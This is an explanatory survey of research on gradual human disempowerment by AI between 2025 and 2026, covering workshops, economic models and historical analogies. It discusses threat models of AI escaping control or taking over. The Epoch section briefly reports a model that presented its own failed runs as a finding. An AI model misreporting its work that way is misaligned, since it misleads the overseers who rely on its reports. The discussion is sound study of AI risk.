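# Research programmes and society-level alignment proposals after the gradual disempowerment debate, 2025–2026

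## The disempowerment argument and the research it called for

Gradual disempowerment is a slow and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud set out the idea in January 2025. They described a world in which people end up with little say over what happens to them even though nobody seizes power. Earlier discussions of AI catastrophe had usually dealt with a sudden event in which AI systems escape control and take over. Over the next two years, other researchers held workshops, drafted institutional reforms, built mathematical models and ran experiments on the problem.

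### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can do practically all the work people can do. Other writers use less demanding definitions. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines it as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judges that Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, "almost" meets this standard. Mollick points out that this definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, which make up a good part of most jobs. The disempowerment argument concerns AGI in the first, broader sense because it depends on whether anybody still needs people's work, though the pressures it describes begin well before AI can do everything.

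An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operator or user wants. Much technical safety research aims at this, since a capable system with some other goal could do great harm. But intent alignment is a relation between one system and whoever runs it. Suppose a firm's managers ask an AI to run the accounts department more cheaply. The AI does so honestly and well, and forty clerks lose their jobs. The system is aligned with the managers, but the clerks, who gave it no instructions, have lost their wages and their means of putting pressure on the firm.

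Gradual disempowerment is a structural risk on the scale of a civilisation. Structural risks come from how institutions and incentives interact, without any single system malfunctioning or any person intending harm. For example, once one firm has replaced its clerks with AI, its competitors must do the same or carry higher costs. Each manager can act sensibly, but their combined decisions can still leave people with less influence than any of the managers would have chosen for them.

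### The argument of January 2025

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why large institutions currently serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is explicit control through voting and consumer choice. The rest is that institutions depend on people in ways nobody designed. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, and a culture needs people to make things and to pay attention to what others have made. An institution that treats people badly enough starts to lose the participation it depends on, which keeps it roughly in line with their interests even where no law or vote does.

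AI can remove institutions' dependence on people. As machines become cheaper or better than humans in one role after another (the authors include decision-making, art and companionship as well as ordinary labour), people at every level of business and government face pressure to use fewer humans, and those who resist lose ground to those who do not. This can happen even if no AI seeks power or disobeys. AI may also make existing faults worse, because an institution that already serves people poorly can use AI to pursue its own ends more effectively.

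The state is one example. A modern government draws much of its revenue from what its citizens earn and spend, so it gains when they are healthy, educated and free to change jobs or start companies, and loses when they strike or emigrate. If AI did most of the work and taxes on AI profits funded the government, another year of schooling would no longer add to revenue, and a general strike would stop very little. Elections might go on as before, but officials would put the budget at risk by driving away AI companies, not by disregarding voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, whose governments live off a resource such as oil. Because these governments depend less on taxing their people, they have less reason to offer them representation.

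Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who had led a team at Anthropic that tested models for alignment, put the point more bluntly in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." On his reading of history, liberal democracy spread because states that educated their citizens and gave them political power built richer economies and better armies. A state whose machines produce its goods and fight its wars has no such reason to keep its citizens free. He expects people without jobs to agitate for a larger share of what AI produces, because they will have no other leverage. Most people today cannot block roads every day because they have jobs. If a third of the population could, he argues, governments would feel compelled to restrict protest, and those that did might outcompete those that kept older liberties. The party in office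 would make little difference, since any party would face the same pressure.

Living on redistribution would also change how citizens regard one another. People who create their own wealth lose little when a neighbour succeeds, but if everybody lives on a share of a fixed public fund, one group's gain is another's loss, and the government has to decide whose way of life deserves support. Duvenaud granted that this rivalry depends on the fund being fixed, since people who together persuade the government to enlarge it would all gain.

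Duvenaud doubts that owning the machines would protect people from disempowerment. He points to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which held the land and the political connections and could see what was happening, but still mostly missed out on the new wealth. He fears that human owners of an AI economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's would be in a similar position, holding legal title to something they neither run nor understand. He told Wiblin that this was one of the fuzzier parts of the story, and that he had no conclusive argument against people collecting a small rent forever.

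He also does not expect the process to look alarming at first. Goods and services get cheaper, politicians with AI advisers represent their voters better, and a long comfortable period may follow. He thinks the danger comes later, after the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce again. People who produce nothing would then have to compete with machines for the resources they need to live, and using an acre to keep one family comfortable might come to seem selfish.

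Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not be able to stop this process even if they notice it, because the economy, culture and the state affect one another. Citizens might use the state to protect their economic position, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and policies that favour them bring in more profit. A state that no longer depends on its citizens may also gain new influence over their beliefs through AI, which makes it harder for them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible. Because human life takes up substantial resources, they think it could end in extinction or something comparable.

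### What the authors suggested, and what they lacked

The paper's suggested responses fall into four groups, one of which is measurement. People can't react to a slow loss of influence unless they can detect it, so the paper proposes indicators for each domain, such as the share of economic output that AI systems direct, counted separately from both labour and capital, or the share of widely consumed culture that AI produces.

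"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes limits on how much influence AI systems acquire. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, or tax AI revenue and use the money to keep people involved in important sectors. The paper's own argument implies that these rules are hard to sustain, because a firm or country that adopts them alone puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals.

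Another group of measures would strengthen people rather than restrain AI. They include faster and more representative democratic procedures, better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining, and AI delegates, which are AI agents that negotiate, vote or deliberate on behalf of a person or group. A delegate might let people keep up with processes that have become too fast or complicated for them, if it represents them faithfully.

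The most ambitious suggestion is research on system-wide alignment, which asks how interlocking institutions that include AI could keep serving people once those institutions no longer need them. The paper describes this problem more than it offers a method for solving it. It acknowledges that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

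The later programmes are attempts to answer that admission. In August 2025 Duvenaud listed only general needs, namely better forecasting, governance and coordination, in place before people lose their practical power to demand them. He conceded that hardly anybody opposes better institutions, but he thought there was too little work on institutional design that uses language models as a tool and treats the outcome as a matter of survival rather than modest improvement. He considered this work even more short of investment, relative to its importance, than research on keeping control of individual AI systems, and also much harder to make progress on. He thought the most likely future was one in which society is partly disempowered by gradual steps and then loses control of its AI systems outright.

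### AI at paid work, and a chronology

How soon the argument becomes practical depends on how much paid work AI can take over. In October 2025, the data company Scale and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The median project took the professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects at the start. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

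Work inside an organisation, however, often lacks the clear brief that freelance projects come with. The research institute Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's tasks, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the criteria for a human employee's work. The work on every task would still have needed revision or been sent back to its author. One model set too low a budget for its own experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a finding. But Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task from the test because a model now did it acceptably most of the time. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that a November test of newer models again found none that met the employee standard.

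The main dates, for the research and for the technology it concerns, are these:

- **January 2025.** Kulveit and colleagues publish the disempowerment argument.
- **May 2025.** A list of concrete research projects follows.
- **July 2025.** The argument reaches the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading venue of the field, where Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put their conclusion in the title: humanity faces existential risk from gradual disempowerment. That summer researchers also hold the first of three workshops on stable outcomes after AGI.
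- **August 2025.** Duvenaud describes the research as still at a "beta" stage. In the same year another group proposes full-stack alignment, which would align AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time.
- **October 2025.** The Remote Labor Index appears.
- **July 2026.** The best score on the index stands at 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.
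- **November 2026.** Fable 5.2 roughly doubles the 21% that Anthropic lists for the next-best models.

### Kinds of evidence

The work that followed the paper is of several kinds, which can establish different things. A meeting of experts can show which questions informed people take seriously and where they disagree, but their agreement doesn't test whether a claim is true. A proposal, such as a new voting procedure or a way of recording values that an AI can use, shows that a remedy can at least be specified, and the more detailed it is, the easier it is for others to find the flaw. Formal models can support a stronger claim, that under stated assumptions people's influence must fall or can survive. Their main use may be to show which assumption the result depends on, but whether real firms and governments satisfy that assumption is an empirical question. In experiments where language models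 play negotiators or citizens, researchers can change one condition and see what difference it makes, though the setting is far simpler than a society. Observations of how people use AI, or of wages and public spending, concern the real world, but they rarely isolate a cause and may not distinguish a person who is losing influence from one who is happily delegating a chore. Funding and staffing records are the best guide to how much work people are doing on the problem, but have no bearing on whether the argument is right. Published argument can reveal a gap in the reasoning, and replies from alignment researchers outside these programmes also give some idea of whether the programmes have persuaded anyone who was not already involved.

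## The three workshops on stable outcomes after AGI

*Gradual Disempowerment* said that nobody had a plan, and four of its six authors then invited people to look for one. With a few colleagues, they ran workshops in Vancouver in July 2025 and San Diego that December, and scheduled a third in Berkeley for May 2026. Economists, political scientists, lawyers and philosophers spoke alongside machine-learning researchers. All three workshops were about which social arrangements could last after AGI and still be good for people. Events with similar names had other subjects. The *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026, was about which research would stay relevant after AGI. Foresight Institute's *After AGI*, alongside ICML 2026 in Seoul, was about turning AI's capabilities into shared benefits.

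### What would make an arrangement last

The organisers were looking for what they called civilisational equilibria, social arrangements that could persist after AGI because no actor able to upset them has a reason to do so.

Suppose every country agrees to keep human judges. Human courts are slow and expensive, so a country that switches to AI judges attracts companies that want quick rulings, and the others lose business until they switch too. The agreement is therefore not an equilibrium, however popular it is. It could become one if the other countries refused to enforce AI rulings, since the first country to switch would then gain nothing. It could also last if no single country could switch, for instance if a few cautious suppliers controlled the technology.

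A stable arrangement may still be terrible. Raymond Douglas, one of the organisers, remarked after the second workshop that governments might become so powerful that revolution is impossible, which would make a tyranny very stable. Participants were looking for something that could replace the state's need for its citizens.

### Vancouver, July 2025

The first workshop took place on 14 July 2025, according to an attendee's notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025). David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised it, with support from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, where Duvenaud holds a chair. The participants came from universities, AI companies, government, philanthropy and research organisations.

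Recordings of all thirteen talks are online, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* gives their lengths. The two keynotes last 29 and 23 minutes, and one other talk lasts 13. The other ten last five to eight minutes each, so their speakers could state a position but had little time to defend a model.

Joe Carlsmith opened by asking whether good values can survive competition with agents that only want to replicate. Morgan MacInnes and Liam Patell disagreed about whether rivalry between states erodes their citizens' welfare. Jacob Steinhardt talked about how future AIs will influence their own development, and Tianyi Qiu presented experiments on AI's influence on culture. Ryan Lowe, Aviv Ovadya and Kirthana Singh Khurana each spoke about institutions.

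Other speakers discussed who would hold power. Fazl Barez of Oxford compared the AI capabilities that strengthen states with those that strengthen citizens. Schaeffer's notes list four features of AI that Barez considered politically dangerous: it takes in enormous amounts of data, nobody can inspect its reasoning, it makes decisions without a person involved, and it works too fast for democratic oversight. Stephen Casper, of MIT and the UK's AI Security Institute, discussed very capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If these models spread, a stable arrangement has to work even when a great many people have powerful AI, and Casper looked at practices that could reduce the danger in that situation.

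Richard Ngo gave the second keynote. He had worked on AGI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI before leaving to do independent research on coalitions and cooperation, according to The Metagame's *The Case For Virtue Ethics In The Age of AGI*. Ngo expects future beings to differ enormously in intelligence and power. If he is right, people cannot rely on equality to protect them, and he proposed that they aim for "healthy asymmetric" relations, like those between parents and children. A small child cannot force its parents to feed it, but it usually does well because they want it to.

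Ngo's arrangement would last because the powerful have no wish to end it, so it depends on how they come to care. Somebody in the audience asked how to get the love and care started. By Schaeffer's account, Ngo answered that an earlier version of his picture had been a kind of aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable agents counted. He was now trying to combine it with modern egalitarianism, and much work remained. The comparison with parents has other gaps. Evolution gave parents their attachment to their children, courts and relatives can step in when it fails, and most children grow up to be their parents' equals. People living alongside far more capable AI would have none of this unless somebody arranged it in advance.

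**Erkers's two scenarios.** Beatrice Erkers, who runs the Existential Hope programme at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, presented two scenarios in which people steer AI away from such inequality. She and Linda Petrini had written them up at length for the AI Pathways project, after interviewing experts and taking several rounds of comments. The institute credits 26 contributors, including Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The scenarios run to 2035, and the institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents them as starting points for criticism, not predictions.

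In the tool-AI scenario, developers coordinate to limit how far AI systems can act on their own. The hope is that powerful systems that assist people can provide many of the benefits usually expected from AGI. In the other scenario, d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), development is fast but spread across many places, and it concentrates on technologies that protect people.

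Tool AI would keep anyone from building the systems that make people unnecessary, while d/acc would keep any one actor from becoming strong enough to dominate the others. Both leave part of the disempowerment problem unsolved. Tool AI requires every capable developer to hold back even when a more autonomous product would earn more, so it faces the same competitive pressure that the disempowerment argument starts from. Decentralisation protects people against a single ruler, but many small firms can replace their workers as thoroughly as one large firm can. Erkers discussed the trade-off between safety and speed, and ways of combining the two scenarios, in Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). The project also posted forecasting questions about milestones in each scenario on Metaculus, with a $5,000 prize for the best comments, so at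 least some of the scenarios' claims can be checked against events.

In his *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025), Duvenaud wrote that he wished he had asked the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones, partly because this would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the thinking was. He thought nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible course of events in which human interests are respected after AGI. He did not think doom was certain, but the best plan he knew of was still to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold", which is a weak plan given his doubts about whether property rights would protect people.

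Duvenaud had hoped the event would make more people notice that there was no plan. Afterwards he worried that it would instead make it look as though experts were calmly handling the situation. The worry seems fair, because the institute's own account quotes it near the top and then goes through the talks with their running times, as an account of any other conference would. He saw no good alternative, because he thought a conference about the absence of a plan would be unproductive and attract little attention.

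### San Diego, December 2025

The second workshop took place on 3 December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. Casper and Maria Kostylew joined Duvenaud, Douglas and Kulveit as organisers. Attendance was free but by invitation. The organisers wanted people from machine learning, political science, macroeconomics, history and mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that self-interested choices lead to a good result.

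Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set a narrower brief this time in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*. They assumed that AI will eventually be transformative and that people will be able to control or align advanced AI, then asked what comes next. Under economics, they asked how to redistribute economic power in a politically stable way. Under culture, they asked what happens when AI companions and AI art are more compelling than human ones. The governance questions included how to keep people involved in decisions when machines decide faster and better.

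The draft programme listed a talk on concrete mechanisms for slow loss of control by Deger Turan, chief executive of Metaculus and another co-author of the disempowerment paper. It also listed Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind on resisting disempowerment, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon on human power after AGI, Alex Tamkin of Anthropic on automation and augmentation, and Ivan Vendrov of the image-generation company Midjourney on "supercooperation" as an alternative to superintelligence. The organisers began posting videos and transcripts in January 2026, starting with the economist Anton Korinek's.

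Participants were divided despite the assumption that alignment is solvable. Douglas noticed that one camp thought alignment was easy and wanted to work on everything else, while another thought it was hard and hoped the discussion would persuade people to halt AGI altogether. He found the tension between them productive.

### Millidge on competition and values

Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra gave a keynote that he also published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). He considered a world of perhaps trillions of competing AIs, whereas much writing about AI risk concerns a single system that outgrows all the others and whose values then determine the outcome. The usual fear about a world of competing AIs, which comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", is that agents that value anything besides their own survival and growth will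 use resources on it and lose to agents that don't, until such values disappear.

Millidge doubts that competition works like this. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. One reason is that the more common a species gets, the more other species gain by specialising against it. He also argues that harsh competition produced human values. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight one another, so evolution favoured affection and friendship, as well as the anger that makes people punish cheats. Other animals have versions of these drives, so he thinks a society of AIs might develop something similar.

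It would do so only under certain conditions, most of which come from the theory of repeated games. Suppose, using invented payoffs, that two agents meet repeatedly and each earns 3 whenever both cooperate. An agent that cheats earns 5 once, but its partner never cooperates again, so it earns only 1 at every later meeting. If the chance of meeting again is always *p*, permanent cooperation earns an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*) and cheating earns 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more. But if one agent is so strong that it can take 4 at every later meeting, whatever its partner does, cheating is better for that agent however likely the two are to meet again.

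Agents therefore need roughly equal power, something to gain from working together, and a memory of how others have behaved. Millidge added that they must be able to communicate well, and that cheating must be possible, since many human values exist to prevent it. His last condition is limited computing power. "Thou shalt not steal" is a rule of thumb that saves people from working out each time whether a theft would benefit them. An AI that could always do the calculation might cooperate forever without having anything a moral philosopher would call a value.

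Millidge described several ways AIs might fail to meet these conditions. They might read one another's minds so well that cheating becomes impossible, or merge instead of trading. Gaps in power might become very large, although he pointed out that the strongest agent can still be weaker than all the others combined, which leaves room for coalitions.

Readers of the *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop, San Diego* on the forum LessWrong raised serious objections. One reader could imagine machines with their own equivalents of trust, affection and play, but saw no good reason to expect these to include humans. Another distinguished caring about a friend from having learned that friendly behaviour is useful. This reader argued that people drop learned habits as soon as they stop being useful, so an AI that cooperates out of habit or calculation would betray its partners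 once circumstances changed. A third asked how humans have treated the planet's other, less powerful species. Millidge agreed with much of this. He replied that competition can produce goodness, and did so in human evolution, but does not always do so, and that cooperation among AIs need not involve humans.

People who produce nothing that AIs need would fail the condition of roughly equal power, so Millidge's equilibrium could be stable and still exclude them. He told the audience that he did not have really good answers to this problem. He tentatively suggested aligning as many AIs as possible, so that they can band together against the others, and giving them different values that overlap on what is good for humans. He also hoped that brain-computer interfaces would let people take part directly, since speech is far too slow.

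### The cost of a global basic income

If AI eliminates wages, one obvious remedy is to pay everyone a basic income. Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, which works on how to share the wealth from AI, gave a talk in San Diego on what this would involve. One lesson Douglas drew from the meeting was that a proper global basic income would be enormously expensive.

Douglas did not give a figure, but ten dollars a day for 8.2 billion people comes to about $30 trillion a year. A study described in UBC Science's *Basic income could solve global poverty and stop environmental destruction, study finds* put the cost of a worldwide basic income at $41.6 trillion, or nearly $15 per person per day. The study equated this to about 30% of world output, which implies total output of almost $140 trillion. The ten-dollar version would therefore take more than a fifth of world output, or about a quarter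 at market exchange rates, which give a lower output figure. An income of $3,650 a year would transform life in the poorest countries, but it is far less than a worker in a rich country would lose.

Current proposals for raising the money fall well short. Equal Right's *Global Basic Income* suggests starting with a charge of $135 per tonne of carbon dioxide. On emissions of around 38 billion tonnes a year, this would raise roughly $5 trillion, or $1.70 per person per day, and the amount would shrink as emissions fell. Paying only people below the poverty line would cost much less, $7.1 trillion in the UBC study, but it would not help an accountant in Toronto who had lost her job to AI.

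One reader told Douglas that the claim seemed wrong because AI would create so much wealth that even a small basic income, paid for with perhaps 1% of AI companies, would give everyone on Earth a far better life. The reader added that prices would collapse, because AGI alone might make physical labour ten times cheaper and cognitive labour a thousand times cheaper.

For $30 trillion to be 1% of world output, output would have to be about 22 times what it is now. That would take about a century at 3% annual growth, about 17 years at 20%, and less than eight at 50%. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek mentioned the two higher rates as numbers he had heard and said he had no idea which was right. He suggested thinking about how long robots and server farms would take to double their own number. He also estimated that only 10 to 20% of the economy is purely cognitive work, so extremely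 cheap cognitive work would not be enough without robots to do the physical work.

Sharing the profits of a single very successful company would also give each person little. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal described by the Future of Life Institute, AI companies would promise to share their profits above some very high threshold, such as 1% of world output. No company has come close to earning that much. If one did and gave all of it away, each person would receive less than 50 cents a day.

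Falling prices make people better off only if prices fall faster than incomes. Korinek expects wages to fall faster than the price of energy, and food takes a lot of energy to produce. A worker whose pay drops by 90% while food gets 50% cheaper can buy only a fifth as much food as before.

Douglas accepted in his reply that growth might eventually pay for a global basic income, but he was concerned about how to get there. Some mixture of massive taxation and massive growth would have to come first, and the economy would be nothing like usual during that period. A system set up beforehand would have to survive the upheaval, but if people wait until the money exists, those who need it may have little leverage left to demand it.

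In one of Korinek's simulations, automation raises wages until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and then wages plummet. He stressed that the threshold depends on the values he chose, but if it is roughly right, the period in which a basic income looks unnecessary could end suddenly. Revenue from labour taxes would shrink at the same time, so he would move first to taxing consumption and later to taxing the accumulation of AI capital. He noted that only the fringes of politics currently take a basic income or similar policies seriously.

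The two sides disagree less about whether the world could one day afford a basic income than about whether anyone would still be able to insist on it. The second question is the disempowerment argument again, and economic growth does not resolve it. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* argues for a global dividend paid from AI wealth, and treats this difficulty as a reason to start planning it now.

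### How far the discussion got

Douglas was more encouraged after the San Diego workshop than Duvenaud had been after Vancouver. He wrote that nobody had good answers about how the world could be nice for humans after AGI, but that people seemed to be starting to converge on useful perspectives and angles of attack. His examples included Korinek's point about relative prices and Millidge's claim that many animals share human values, which LessWrong readers later disputed. Millidge's claim may still be useful, but agreement at the workshop did not predict how others would receive it.

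Another attendee was less impressed, and reported fairly little specific, technical discussion of the economics and politics of a post-AGI world. This attendee thought this was mainly because it isn't anyone's job to think about these questions, and only secondarily because they are difficult. That seems plausible, since most of the speakers had full-time jobs doing something else, and a one-day meeting can gather ideas they already have but gives them little time to develop new ones. Schaeffer similarly couldn't tell whether one of the Vancouver talks was "full of platitudes" or "clearly wrong".

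Douglas also noticed that people seemed to become less gloomy when they saw others working hard on the problem, and more gloomy when they thought about it themselves. He wondered whether this was a selection effect. One reader was surprised that effort would reassure anyone, since the amount of work going into a problem is weak evidence of whether it will be solved. Duvenaud had worried that outsiders would be falsely reassured, and Douglas's observation suggests that participants can be too.

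Selection also limits what the participants' agreement can establish. Douglas wrote that the topic is niche enough to attract mostly people who care about it. Korinek mentioned a prediction by Daron Acemoglu, whom he called the most cited economist in the world, that AI will add only 0.07% a year to growth. Somebody who believes this has little reason to attend a workshop that begins by assuming AI will be transformative, so the attendees' agreement is weak evidence against his prediction. Their failure to find a plan is more informative, because the organisers had invited the people most likely to have one, and somebody would probably have brought up a convincing plan if one had been in circulation.

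### Berkeley, May 2026

The organisers planned the third workshop for 23 and 24 May 2026 at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026), they asked which good stable states people might hope to reach, and which assumptions about civilisation AGI would break. One question under the political economy theme was whether any equilibrium preserves human values that do not help anyone compete, which was close to Carlsmith's question in Vancouver.

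The other two themes focused more on the AIs themselves. One covered the roles AIs might take on in society, including what it would mean for them to be independent economic actors and what would shape their dispositions. The other, cultural and moral change, covered where AIs' values and beliefs will come from and whether different minds would converge on any notions of goodness. Millidge's talk had raised much the same issue five months earlier.

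David Krueger, a co-author of the disempowerment paper, was due to speak on the mechanics of pausing AGI, which the San Diego workshop's assumptions had left little room to discuss. The programme also listed Samuel Hammond on statecraft, Michael Muthukrishna on cultural evolution and alignment, Sean Lavelle on military instability, David Dalrymple on a "flourishing coalition" and Anton Leicht on what he called the permanent periphery. Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and Seb Krier were also due to speak.

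In early November 2026, Duvenaud's newest LessWrong post was still the announcement of this workshop. He had published neither a summary like the one he wrote after Vancouver nor a call for a fourth meeting, so it is unclear whether the convergence Douglas saw in San Diego continued.

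## The project list of May 2025 and who took it up

On 29 May 2025, before the first workshop took place, Raymond Douglas posted *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* on LessWrong. It was the first research agenda to come out of the disempowerment paper he had co-written, and it began to divide the paper's argument into separate projects. In a forum discussion, Duvenaud had called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than research on AI systems that behave well until they are strong enough to seize power.

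Douglas aimed for breadth over depth and admitted that many details were missing. He thought a smart, motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours. That can only be an estimate for getting started, because he also said the most ambitious project, a theory of how a civilisation and its members shape each other's goals, would require a new subfield.

### Testing the argument itself

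The disempowerment argument is easiest to explain if every other AI problem is held constant. Douglas wanted somebody to work out what happens when these problems develop together, including misaligned AI, coups, AI that improves itself and dangerous technology in many hands. His example was putting all advanced AI development into a single nationalised laboratory. This would probably reduce racing between companies, and with it the risk of misalignment, and it would also make misuse less likely. But it might make a coup easier, and it could leave citizens weaker against the state even without a coup. The full project would involve analysing many policies this way, under different assumptions about which danger arrives first, and identifying those that help in nearly every case.

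He also collected the main objections to the paper and asked for the best version of each, including the extra assumptions it requires. Some critics expect people to keep pace by owning a share of everything, as an index fund does. Others expect aligned AI to solve the problem, or think people will have enough reason to solve it without special effort. Others expect technology to favour defence and citizens' ability to organise, or think the answer is mostly more democracy.

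One objection is that the economy will grow faster than people's share of it shrinks. If that share fell from 60% to 1% while output grew a hundredfold, people would still be about two thirds richer than before. As with a global basic income, whether that protects them depends on relative prices and on their power to enforce their claim. To give the kind of answer Douglas wanted, researchers would have to assess both.

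For Duvenaud, the hope that aligned AI will solve the problem depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everybody gets smarter together. He imagines neighbouring states in an arms race, each advised by an AGI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make binding threats first and so block a settlement that less intelligent negotiators would have reached. He said he was not certain which would happen.

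Many readers had taken the paper to be almost entirely about competition. Douglas thought this mistake had practical consequences, because such readers might believe that controlling competition would be enough. He suggested imagining a world government strong enough to regulate all competition. Its officials could still build coalitions, flatter their superiors and buy votes. Technology can also harm people without giving anyone a competitive advantage, as some drugs do when they strengthen one drive at the expense of the rest of a person's life.

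### Which future to aim for

Douglas was spending most of his own time on positive futures that are coherent and feasible. He expected the most attractive futures to be among the hardest to reach. A finished proposal would have to specify how people exert influence in that future, how much AI systems may decide for people's own good, and whether society could keep running at human speed for any length of time. It would then work backwards to what the world should look like in two or three years. He also wanted people to consider the option of never building AGI.

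The project list had little earlier work to build on. Duvenaud wrote that he had spent two years asking people at the major AI companies, including founders, what a good future after AGI would look like, and that most had clearly not thought much about it. The closest thing to a plan he had found was a checklist by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, which had almost nothing on power, the state or the role of people after AGI.

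Duvenaud's own forecast depends heavily on which outcomes count as good. He told Wiblin that he put the chance of doom by 2100, meaning the destruction of almost everything he values, at 70 to 80%. His estimate would fall to 5 or 10% if he counted a world where thriving competitors had replaced humanity as a good outcome.

### Property rights and other foundations

Douglas expects property rights to fail by default, while some people reject the disempowerment argument because they expect those rights to hold. He complained that many existing models assume property rights, and he proposed treating them as something that can weaken, along with currency, legal rights, norms against aggression and even people's sense of being individuals. A finished study would examine when and how one of these has broken down, build a model in which it can fail, and identify what would strengthen it.

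Such a study would also have to examine how much property protects people when the law does hold. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson finds the economic argument in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues unconvincing on this point. He argues that wages would disappear but people would still own capital, which AI could invest for them, though he concedes that only a small fraction of people would own it. Ian Turner, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the paper, suspected that AIs would earn more on their capital than people do and end up owning all the capital.

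Davidson's suggestion would close the gap in returns, but people would still have to spend some of their returns on living. Suppose people start with 99% of all wealth, property-owning AIs have the other 1%, and both earn 10% a year. If people spend half of their returns and the AIs reinvest everything, people will hold less than half of all wealth after 99 years. They would also be more than a hundred times richer than at the start, so this made-up example does not settle the dispute.

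Duvenaud uses an analogy to show how even owners with secure property could lose out. Some monkeys own a valuable forest next to a human city, where honest humans represent them. As the city's economy grows, companies bid more and more for the land, and the government raises taxes on it to match. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and they then go broke paying rent, although nobody has stolen from them. A model that assumes secure property rights would not capture this outcome unless it included land prices and land taxes.

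### The British aristocracy as a test case

Douglas wanted essays on past shifts of power. His examples included Japan before and after the Meiji Restoration, the East India Company's rule in India, the printing press, and Norway, whose government remained accountable to its citizens after oil made the country rich. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so it could show whether institutions built in advance survive a windfall. But the Norwegian government still depends on its citizens' work and taxes.

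The decline of the British aristocracy is closer to the danger the paper describes, because a ruling group lost most of its power with very little violence. In the middle of the nineteenth century a few thousand families owned most of the land, sat in the House of Lords and supplied most cabinet ministers. In 1846 a Parliament full of landowners repealed the Corn Laws, the tariffs that had kept up the price of their grain. The repeal did them little harm for a generation. Then railways and steamships brought cheap wheat from the American prairies, and between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s the British price fell by about half, and rents on arable land fell too.

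By then the landowners were losing the means to reverse the decision. Parliament widened the vote in 1867 and again in 1884. In 1894 it introduced a tax on inherited estates, and the top rate rose from 8% to 40% by 1919. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that included new land taxes. The government then threatened to create enough new peers to outvote them, and in 1911 the Lords gave up their veto.

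At least two parts of this history bear on Douglas's question. First, the landowners gave up their tariff while they still controlled Parliament, but they had lost that control by the time the losses came. Second, they fared unevenly. Duvenaud told Wiblin that, as far as he understood, the aristocracy ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. That fits estates that depended on grain, but not families who owned coal or land in London. The Dukes of Westminster, for example, are still among the richest people in Britain. Ownership protected those who held something the new economy needed, so a useful study would compare the two groups and ask what people might own that an AI economy could not do without.

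Matthew Barnett, who has worked at Epoch AI, replied to Kulveit and colleagues that the aristocracy's decline was mostly benign, because aristocrats did not necessarily live worse and most other people lived better. He thinks a similar shift of power towards AIs could be good if their interests count morally. In his view, people would keep their property and trade with AIs, much as retired people live comfortably off their savings. He added that the law keeps most people safe today, even though each of them is far weaker than the rest of society combined.

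The comparison fails partly because aristocrats could join the people who were displacing them, whereas a person cannot become an AI. Aristocrats became company directors, married into industrial and American fortunes, and sent their sons into the professions. The mill owners also needed the same property law as the dukes, because a government that could seize an estate could seize a factory. AIs might need human property law for the same reason if they owned things under it, but Barnett would have to show that. Turner asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a law that kept humans out of their habitat. The aristocracy was also a tiny minority whose loss benefited nearly everyone else, but in the case of AI, humanity is the group that loses its position.

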